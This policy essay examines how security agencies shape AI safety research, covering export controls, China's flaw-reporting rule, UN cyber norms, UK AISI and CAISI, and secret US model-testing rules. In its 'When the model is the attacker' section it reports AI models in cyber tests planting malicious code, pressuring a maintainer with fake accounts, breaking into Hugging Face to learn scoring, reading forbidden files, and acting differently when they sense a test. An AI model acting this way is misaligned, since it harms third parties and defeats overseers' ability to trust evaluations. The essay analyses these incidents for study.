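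The Wassenaar exemption would be harder to apply to an AI model. A flaw report is recognisable and has a known recipient, but a model's developer often can't tell whether a request to find bugs comes from a defender. An exemption for defenders who use such models would probably have to depend on who they are as well as what they are doing, which requires some kind of vetting. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris compares the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models with the 2013 mistake.

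### China's 48-hour rule

China instead requires companies to report flaws to the state. Regulations published in July 2021 and in force from that September give a company two days after learning of a flaw in its product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix exists unless they coordinate with the company and the ministry. They also may not release exploit code or exaggerate how serious a flaw is.

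Some of this resembles ordinary coordinated disclosure, but the main difference is that a government learns of the flaw while users are still exposed to it. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), researchers as well as companies must inform the state before the software's maker. The wording of the regulations is narrower, since the two-day deadline applies only to providers of network products. But when a researcher tells a company about a flaw, the company must report it, so the ministry learns of it either way.

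The rule's vagueness alone may make people cautious. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, found a flaw in Log4j, which is widely used open-source software. He privately told the volunteers who maintained it, which is good practice anywhere. The ministry then suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the government. *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022) could not establish whether officials relied on the new regulations or on a clause in Alibaba's contract.

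The reports also reach organisations outside the ministry. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, traced them to China's national emergency response team, CNCERT/CC, which shares flaws with partners including an office of the Ministry of State Security (China's main civilian spy agency) and a contractor with links to military hacking. According to The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities*, official guidance also encourages companies to share flaws directly with a database that the spy agency oversees.

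Misuse has some precedent. Lawfare describes how attackers used an iPhone exploit from a Chinese hacking contest against Uyghurs, a persecuted minority. Microsoft, with less than a year of data, thought the 2021 rule had "likely" increased Chinese hackers' use of previously unknown flaws.

The rule may also help Chinese defenders. If security companies can see the ministry's reports, they can start looking for attacks before a fix is ready. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies have this access. They still advised the United States against copying the system, because companies usually fix reported flaws too quickly for the US government to make much defensive use of the information, and because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract foreign spies.

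### What happened to public reporting?

The number of published flaws fell most clearly in China's own public database for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. The database published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso think its operators were waiting for fixes before publishing. But if the ministry had been passing reports to manufacturers, the fixes should have appeared and the numbers should have recovered. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso it was reporting flaws in its products to the ministry, received no reports in return, and was hearing much less from researchers in China.

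This evidence is worrying but limited. It covers one kind of product and one company's experience, and researchers may also have searched less for flaws. Reports to foreign companies in general are a better test of whether the rule hurt defenders elsewhere.

Scott and colleagues looked at whom Microsoft, Apple, Red Hat and other software companies publicly credited with finding flaws. They compared the number of credits before and after three events: the release of a first draft of the Chinese legislation in July 2020, the publication of the regulations a year later, and their entry into force in September 2021. For Microsoft, they also estimated how many credits Chinese organisations would have received if earlier trends had continued.

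Microsoft's credits to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July. They averaged about 11 a month over the following months, compared with the 27 the model predicted. Nearly the whole fall came from one company, Qihoo 360, whose teams had earned 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020 and earned 11 afterwards. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese draft reduced credits.

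On June 5, the United States had put Qihoo on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. Scott and colleagues considered this the most likely cause. Microsoft had also changed its rewards for reporting flaws, but other companies kept reporting the kinds of flaw that Qihoo had specialised in. The data for Apple and VMware showed no significant change at any of the three dates. In this data, the American trade restriction seems to have harmed flaw reporting more visibly than the Chinese rule did.

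The fall in credits may overstate the loss. Credits without a named country rose by a similar amount for about five months, perhaps because Microsoft was still fixing flaws that Qihoo had reported earlier and preferred not to credit the company by name. Total credits then declined, which suggests that some reports did stop. The study also covers only about six months after China's rule took effect, so it could have missed a slower effect.

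American officials may have had good reasons to restrict Qihoo, but they also cut off a source of free reports of flaws in software that Americans use. Before listing a company that finds many flaws, officials could authorise it to keep reporting them. This would give the company little, since the useful information goes to the people who fix the software.

### Huawei and the incident responders

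A similar problem affected the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which exists to share warnings among hundreds of teams from governments, companies and universities around the world. Its members exchange information about attacks and flaws, much of it in confidence. The United States put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and in September FIRST, which is based in the United States, suspended Huawei's membership.

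FIRST said that it regretted the decision and had made it because of the export restrictions. It could not easily rely on their exemption for public information, because members join partly to learn things that are not yet public.

Other members could still contact Huawei directly, and nobody seems to have published a count of the warnings it missed. The likely harm was slower repairs, which would leave networks exposed in the many countries that used Huawei's equipment, including some American allies. But some members may have felt safer sharing sensitive information without Huawei present, given the risk that the company would pass it to the Chinese state.

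Officials later fixed a related problem for technical standards. American companies had been staying away from standards meetings because they feared that talking to a company on the Entity List might count as an export. In September 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) authorised more of these exchanges so that export controls would not impede American participation and leadership. Officials can therefore protect a technical forum without removing anyone from the list. But standards work had strong commercial support, and an authorisation for it does not cover the daily exchange of warnings about attacks.

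FIRST's difficulty and China's rule suggest that a technical channel between rivals works only if the law lets people use it and they trust the other side not to hand their reports to its hackers. The United States weakened the legal permission, and China weakened the trust. A shared system for reporting flaws in AI models would need both.

### What did the United Nations agree?

Diplomats have tried to protect some of this technical work through norms. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under one, governments should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. Under another, they should not harm the systems of another country's emergency response teams or use their own teams for malicious activity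 abroad. This is a little like the protection given to medics in war, who lose it if they fight.

A new group of 25 experts tried to go further, but its talks broke down in June 2017, mainly over international law. The United States and its allies wanted the report to confirm that the right of self-defence, the law of armed conflict and the law on countermeasures apply to cyber operations. Cuba's expert replied that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war and justify unilateral punishment by powerful states. The American expert, Michele Markoff, concluded that governments that refused to accept these rules believed they could act without limits.

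Relations between Russia and the West were also poor by then, after war broke out in Ukraine and Russia interfered in the 2016 American election. In 2018 the General Assembly created two rival processes, a Russian-backed working group open to every member state and another small expert group backed by the United States.

The working group and the expert group both reached agreement in 2021, although many people had expected them to diverge further. The working group left the law of armed conflict out of its report, while the expert group included a cautious reference to it. Both reaffirmed the 2015 norms. The expert group also explained how governments could carry them out, for example by adopting policies on coordinated disclosure and considering legal protection for researchers.

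A second working group finished in July 2025 by agreeing to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. Its founding report provided for an organisational session by March 2026, then yearly plenary meetings, a review every five years and two specialised groups, one of them to help countries improve their defences. The Mechanism takes substantive decisions by consensus, so its members can keep talking through a crisis but any of them can block a new commitment. Its first year was bound to be mostly procedural, and it is too early to expect the Mechanism to affect what states do.

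### Did the norms change anything?

States have a poor record of restraint. In December 2015, months after the experts agreed that states should spare critical infrastructure, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence.

The norm on reporting vulnerabilities has a similar problem. WannaCry spread using an exploit the NSA had developed for a flaw in Windows. The agency had reportedly kept the flaw secret for years before hackers leaked the exploit, and Microsoft released a fix only in March 2017. That November the United States published its rules for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* says this process generally favours disclosure. The rules are consistent with the norm, but embarrassment over WannaCry is at least as likely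 to be why they were published.

China agreed to the expert group's guidance on responsible reporting in May 2021 and published its 48-hour rule about six weeks later. It can argue that the rule follows the guidance because it requires companies to fix flaws and tell their users about them. Its use of CNCERT/CC, the national response team, is harder to defend. If the spy agency or its contractors use flaws they got through the team to attack foreign networks, China is arguably using the team in the way the 2015 norm forbids. Outsiders can see who receives the reports, but can rarely prove where a particular exploit came from.

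Even governments that supported the norms moved slowly. In April 2022, only four of the European Union's 27 members had a national policy on coordinated disclosure, and nine had not started on one, according to figures cited by Scott and colleagues. Most governments had not done the administrative work, which is a different problem from rivals cheating each other.

There is little public evidence that states often attack one another's emergency response teams. That could mean the norm against it works, or that spies have more valuable targets. The talks have also produced some practical cooperation, such as a directory launched in 2024 that lists whom governments can call in another country during a serious incident.

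Technical cooperation seems not to have depended much on diplomatic agreement. Defenders shared information about WannaCry in the month before the 2017 talks collapsed, and incident responders kept working together afterwards. Diplomats can help by protecting these contacts and providing phone numbers. It would probably have been a mistake to make this cooperation wait for agreement on the law of war.

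### The cybercrime convention and security researchers

The UN cybercrime convention, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, will bind the countries that ratify it once forty have done so. It requires them to make it a crime to intentionally access a computer system "without right". Countries may, but need not, limit the offence to people who get past security measures or have dishonest intentions.

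This matters because many researchers find flaws in systems they don't have permission to test. The convention's article on hacking tools protects authorised testing, which does not help these researchers. Another article encourages governments to recognise the contribution of legitimate security researchers, but only as far as domestic law allows. Defenders of the convention can fairly say that it lets countries protect good-faith research, but critics can reply that it also lets countries prosecute the same research and ask other governments for help with the evidence.

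Researchers already face this risk under national laws. Scott and colleagues describe a German researcher who came under investigation after finding flaws in a political party's campaign app. They also describe an American reporter whom Missouri threatened with legal action after he found teachers' Social Security numbers exposed on a public website. In May 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. Similar protection for people who test AI models is still in dispute.

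The Justice Department's policy does not bind U.S. state prosecutors or prosecutors in other countries. Wassenaar's negotiators put their exemption into the common text and expected every member to adopt it. But the convention leaves similar protection up to each government, so a researcher who finds the same flaw in ten countries may have to check ten sets of laws before reporting it.

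## What do security agencies bring to safety research, and what do they crowd out?

In the disputes over encryption, germs and hacking tools, security officials mostly got in researchers' way. In AI, they also conduct and fund a good deal of the research. Critics worry that people who think mainly about adversaries will neglect failures that don't involve one. The British record gives this worry little support, except on bias. The American record fits it better, although the security framing may not be the cause.

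### Money, staff and early access

Britain was early to spend heavily. In 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025). The institute says it has over 100 technical staff, including people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and "priority access to top models". Few university groups could match that staff or access. The institute also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Its testers can therefore ask people who deal with real intrusions whether a model's new hacking skill matters.

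Early access to a model is valuable because the developer can still change it. A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the AI Security Institute's testing had found many vulnerabilities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even so, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that safeguards are improving but that testers could still get around them in every system they tried.

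The American institute, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so testers can see what a model could do for someone with a jailbreak even if the public version would refuse. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. A company can hire good biologists and hackers, but it needs the government's permission to compare a model's answers with secret information.

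CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so its authority over companies is limited. Other parts of government have more leverage because they are customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

### Building a nuclear classifier

Companies have an especially hard time testing alone whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began working with Anthropic on such tests in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported the work that November, but Anthropic did not disclose the results.

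In August 2025 the partners announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA could not share all its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how they got around this:

1. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment.
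2. They used what they learned to write a list of warning signs, at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts from examples the NNSA supplied, and ran them through the classifier.
5. The NNSA checked the results, and Anthropic used its comments to improve the classifier.

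In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. This means about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, since the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed made up 3.8% of the whole set (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). Real conversations are overwhelmingly harmless, so the test measured missed threats better than false alarms. If the test had 300 prompts, for example, about 80 would have been harmless, and finding no false alarms among them would be compatible with a true rate of almost 4%. That rate would produce a lot of false alarms in a popular product.

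The classifier produced some false positives when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called the project "security theater". In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a model that wasn't trained on nuclear secrets can't reveal any. But such a model might still help someone build a weapon by collecting scattered public facts or solving engineering problems. The classifier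 can also detect users seeking help, whether or not Claude could provide it. Her doubt is still reasonable, because outsiders don't know how much help the NNSA's testers got from Claude.

### The supply-chain label

In February 2026 this partnership was caught up in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for every lawful purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the talks broke down and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk on February 27.

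President Trump also told all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. The Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's products, according to an NNSA spokesperson (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

The Pentagon more typically gives the "supply chain risk" label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The label's scope was also unclear. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the formal notice covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).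 A federal appeals court upheld the label in September, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The outcome of the Energy Department's review does not seem to be public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, has sections on chemical and biological tests but none on nuclear ones. This is only weak evidence that the NNSA's work stopped, because the agency might not want its tests described publicly. Anthropic can keep using its existing classifier, but it would probably need the NNSA's help to update the warning signs. Anthropic also promised to share the method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so other companies could build something similar with the NNSA.

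The label also hurt a security agency. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). At the time, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, was warning that such models could soon speed up cyberattacks and defence.

Research that depends on a security agency can therefore suffer from disputes unrelated to the research. One solution is to keep testing agreements separate from contracts to buy AI. CAISI may already have some of this separation. When it announced its new agreements in May, more than two months after Hegseth's declaration, it presented them as building on earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

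### Would the help have come without the label?

Most of this help started before either institute changed its name. The British taskforce got its £100 million two years before the government replaced "safety" with "security". CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, although it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a British minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that UK AISI has early access because developers respect it. The dates support that claim, although ministers tend to praise their own institutes.

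Security agencies had expertise that was hard to replace, but safety research could draw on it without being labeled "security". A science ministry can pay for testers and computers, but it can't supply the NNSA's knowledge of nuclear weapons. The NNSA was able to contribute this knowledge while the American institute still had "safety" in its name.

The security label may have done more to keep political support for safety research than to win it. Kraus describes how rich democracies shifted their attention in 2025 from AI's risks to its economic benefits. That June, the G7, a group of large advanced economies, issued a statement on AI that didn't use the word "safety". Some American Republicans had also come to see "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. An institute that tests whether AI can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons is easier to defend to such people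 than one that tests for harm in general. If governments had not treated AI as a security problem, they might have cut safety research rather than broadened it.

Even a security institute can be reorganised. In July 2026 Britain's new government abolished the ministry that housed UK AISI. Computer Weekly quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warning that such changes take twelve months, enough time for about three generations of frontier models to be released. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, possibly in part because of its security work.

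### What a focus on adversaries can leave out

Security officials usually look for someone who intends to do harm. This gives testers a clear question, such as how much a model would help a hacker. But no attacker is involved when a hiring tool marks down older applicants or a chatbot gives bad medical advice. Testers also have limited time before a release, so time spent on jailbreaks leaves less for other problems. If developers provide versions of their models without safeguards only for national-security tests, people who study other problems will also have worse access.

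The clearest loss in Britain is research on bias, which UK AISI dropped when it changed its name. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, left the subject to other parts of his department, which lacked the institute's access to unreleased models.

Governments also lost interest in bias for reasons other than security. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Commerce Department's guidance on AI risk. Kraus links this to the administration's dislike of what it considers ideological bias in AI. An American institute that kept "safety" in its name would probably have faced the same pressure.

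Critics of UK AISI also point to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament that the institute's analysis of models before release had not stopped Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. This doesn't show that the institute had the wrong priorities, because making such images is often deliberate misuse, and the institute's remit includes child sexual abuse. Dodds instead asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. The institute can't stop a release, so it can find a problem and still fail to prevent it.

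Safety research may compete for funding more with industrial policy than with work on weapons. The annual report of DSIT, the ministry that Britain abolished, says the government set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to strengthen Britain's AI industry. The government also announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. By comparison, the institute's main grant programme for alignment research had £27 million in February 2026, some of it from outside partners. These sums pay for very different things, but they suggest that a government could find more money for misalignment research without cutting tests for bioweapons.

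### Do military uses lower safety standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a different criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, published by the AI Now Institute in April. They argue that the rush to use AI for national security is weakening the standards engineers use to decide whether a system is safe.

Chauncey Starr was a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found modern risk analysis. He thought engineers should estimate how dangerous a technology is, but society should decide how much danger to accept. He saw leaving that decision to technical experts as a sign of an autocratic society. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life, and a far lower target for designers.

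AI has no agreed limit like this. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have stepped in to set their own, using a supposed arms race with China and speculative fears of extinction to justify rapid military adoption. They accuse these groups of "safety revisionism", or borrowing established engineering terms and changing their meaning. For example, a safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers first agree on a target and then use the safety case to show that the system meets it, whereas in Google DeepMind's safety framework the safety case helps to set the target.

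They point out that a regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and that there is no general certificate for vehicles. Similarly, they argue, a high score on a set of puzzles can't show that a model is reliable enough to help choose military targets.

Khlaaf and Myers West's main example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defence. They say it looked at general capabilities instead of applying established safety practice, and ended by creating a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Yet the Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had inherent security vulnerabilities and were not recommended for operational use. An enemy might, for example, corrupt a model's training data or use a weakness in the commercial version to attack the military one.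 Relaxing safety standards to get ahead of China could therefore leave the United States weaker.

This argument is convincing against using general tests to approve military systems, but less convincing against tests for misuse. According to the paper, UK AISI's approach is similar to Task Force Lima's, but the institute's misuse tests measure what an attacker could do with a model, and passing them doesn't certify the model for military use.

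Traditional thresholds are also hard to apply to misuse. The paper lists four grades for safety systems. Those in the lowest grade fail between 1% and 10% of the times they are needed, and those in the highest between 0.001% and 0.01%. The nuclear classifier missed 5.2% of weapons prompts in testing, so it would get the lowest grade. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of getting past the classifier, 13 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success:

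1 − 0.948^13 ≈ 50%

That would be poor for a barrier. But if the company uses the classifier to spot suspicious users and checks all 13 attempts, it will almost certainly catch at least one, even with the same error rate. This supports Khlaaf and Myers West's view that engineers should judge safety for a particular use.

Their evidence that standards have fallen is thinner. They show companies using words loosely and the Pentagon moving quickly, but they give no example of officials relaxing a numerical limit on risk. A later report, the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), comes closer by describing policy initiatives that would lower nuclear-safety standards so developers could build civil and military nuclear facilities faster. This is a serious concern, but it comes from the rush to build AI, not from testing models for misuse.

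The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly supports their argument. The military wanted fewer limits on how it used AI, but Anthropic asked for more restraint, which doesn't fit their picture of an industry pushing for faster military adoption. Starr would probably have objected to both sides' methods, since neither a company's terms of use nor a deadline from the defense secretary is a democratic decision about acceptable risk.

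Khlaaf and Myers West accept a role for security agencies in AI safety. According to the AI Now Institute's summary of their paper, officials should hold military AI to the same rigorous standards as other dangerous technology. Armed forces already have such standards, so on this view AI testers could learn from traditional military engineers.

### When the model is the attacker

The sharp line between misuse and misalignment became harder to defend in July 2026. During a UK AISI cyber test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had switched on internet access, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. The institute reported no resulting harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

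In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), a study of what had gone wrong. Its researchers reran the scenario with some facts changed. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. A model's answers about right and wrong may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know whether they would behave as well outside a test.

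A security institute ran a cyber test, found misalignment, and then studied it with methods alignment researchers would recognise. This is good evidence against the idea that security agencies crowd out safety research. The misuse test probably exposed the problem faster than a questionnaire about the model's values would have.

Also in July 2026, OpenAI agents in another cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Nobody had told them to attack the company, so this was misalignment, but Hugging Face had to respond much as it would have to human attackers.

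After these incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its September system card, because recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cyber evaluations had made it less certain. The card also reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity.

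The incidents weaken one part of the AI Now argument. Khlaaf and Myers West had complained that companies' warnings about models undermining safety measures were vague and hypothetical, but by the summer of 2026 there were real examples. The incidents also support the argument, because traditional safety engineering might have prevented some of the trouble. An engineer who lists possible hazards before a test would ask what happens if a model with its safeguards off can reach the internet.

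Security agencies are likely to be better at containing such a model than at explaining it. They know how to isolate computers, trace an intrusion and warn other targets, but they have less experience of working out how training produced the behaviour. They may also pay more attention to misalignment that looks like hacking than to less obvious kinds, such as flattering users or doing poor work without admitting it.

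### Comparing the two institutes

UK AISI has studied some of those quieter problems since it was renamed the AI Security Institute. In November 2025 it published misalignment tests of three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. In April 2026 it followed these with work on whether models would sabotage safety research and on how their surroundings affect their behaviour. A paper it published that month found that the phrasing of a user's message affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, announced its first 60 grants in February 2026.

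CAISI's stated agenda is narrower. By November 2026 it had become CAISSI, after President Trump ordered agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence." NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists much the same tasks as the 2025 announcement. Some, such as guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation, have more to do with competition than with safety.

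| Subject | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical misuse | Tested before and after the 2025 renaming | Main focus of its evaluations |
| Misalignment | Several published studies since the renaming, plus grants to outsiders | Research on models that cheat in tests, but no stated task of its own |
| Bias | In its 2023 remit, dropped in 2025 | Not a stated task |
| Sycophancy | Published a study in April 2026 | Not a stated task |
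| Foreign models | Tests some for hacking ability | A stated task, including security flaws and foreign influence |

The comparison is rough, partly because agencies don't publish everything they do. CAISI's evaluations of unreleased models, for example, may include work on misalignment that outsiders can't see. A list of publications is also weak evidence of how many people worked on each subject. UK AISI may have planned some of its alignment research before it was renamed, or might have done more of it under the old name.

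Even so, the two institutes differ more than they would if a security framing determined what researchers study. Both work closely with security agencies and test for similar kinds of misuse, but only the British one has a large public programme on misalignment. Their instructions from ministers probably explain much of the difference. Kyle explicitly included risks from the models themselves in UK AISI's role, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's list of tasks for CAISI included nothing similar for American models.

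Companies' own tests show little sign that work on misuse has crowded out work on misalignment either. Anthropic's September system card has about 14 pages on cyber and nearly 50 on alignment. It also has about seven on bias and related questions, which neither government institute lists among its tasks. But Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations itself. When a government institute drops a subject, companies may keep testing for it, but the public loses an independent check on their results.

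CAISI may find it hard to leave the study of misalignment to others. Its research blog has a post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. Cheating can make a model look better at a task than it is, and deliberate underperformance can make it look less dangerous. So even an agency that only wants to know how well a model can hack has to find out whether the model is behaving honestly during the test.

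## What is lost and gained when tests, thresholds and incidents are kept secret?

Secrecy also limits who can check whether a test is sound. In the spring of 2026, American national-security officials wanted intelligence agencies to test new models, while Commerce Department officials wanted to keep the work with civilians, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Commerce officials argued that if intelligence agencies did the testing, companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and other countries would come to see safety testing as a weapon. President Trump called off signing a draft order on May 21. On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the government up to 30 days to review a new model, down from 90 in the earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The intelligence agencies won the most important point,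 because the director of the NSA decides which models the order covers.

### How the order works

The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up this process:

1. The government builds a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for hacking ability, and chooses the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
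2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts. The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

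Under the order's text, the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer, although people often describe the period as a review before public release.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order bars using this process as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. But that clause doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws, and ten days later officials used export-control law against two Anthropic models. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that companies can come to feel obliged to join a voluntary scheme. The export order probably sped this up, since every other developer had just seen Anthropic lose its newest products.

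The order also set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched in July under the name Gold Eagle. AI developers can use it to share the flaws their models find with the companies that run essential services, to avoid duplicating work. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that it includes developers of open-source models, though officials did not name them. Gold Eagle has begun to collect flaws and rank them by urgency, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. The Treasury leads it. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, questions that choice because most of the government's cyber expertise is elsewhere.

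Secrecy is easy to defend here until a fix is ready. But gathering unrepaired flaws in one place, as the clearinghouse and China's reporting system both do, is risky, though American companies can at least choose not to report. The NSA, which advises on the clearinghouse, also uses software flaws for spying, and the order doesn't forbid it from using the reported ones. Ropes & Gray adds that someone could later subpoena the information a company submits. If officials published each flaw after its repair, along with the date they first heard of it, outsiders could see whether reports had gone unused.

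### A rulebook that only participants have seen

The benchmark and its threshold are classified. The framework that sets out how companies take part is unclassified, but in August the White House decided to keep it private. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, an official says that a document being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials were therefore free to withhold the framework, but the quote doesn't explain why they wanted to. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside advice, or something else.

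Officials may have withheld the framework for security reasons. It is supposed to cover how the government will protect the models it borrows, and those details could help someone steal them. But officials could have removed that part and published the rest.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that even the companies have been relying on memory for what they agreed to, because officials showed them the final version at a meeting but did not let them scan or photograph it. One source described the definition of a covered model as, in effect, "you know what I mean".

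Nolan (2026) pieced together some of the framework's contents in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and the company's employees would have limited access to it.

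The limit on employees could hurt safety research if it applies to the people who study misalignment. They might lose access to the finished model for up to a month, when their findings could still change the release. But the limit could also help, because companies often use unreleased models internally with little outside scrutiny. Testing a nearly finished model also involves a trade-off, since the results describe the product people will use but the developer has less time to fix what the testers find.

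Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Smaller companies that make them worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The gap also matters for security because open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro now come close to Mythos 5 at hacking. The American government can still test such a model after its weights are public, but a 30-day delay is no use by then.

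Critics of the secrecy disagreed about what should replace it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted the rules published because they are meant to protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally favours lighter regulation, saw a licensing regime forming in secret. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge. Hickok (2026) makes the complaint most relevant to researchers in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, pointing out that academics who study AI risk can't find out what the threshold is, how officials set it, or whether they apply it consistently. The order also doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress.

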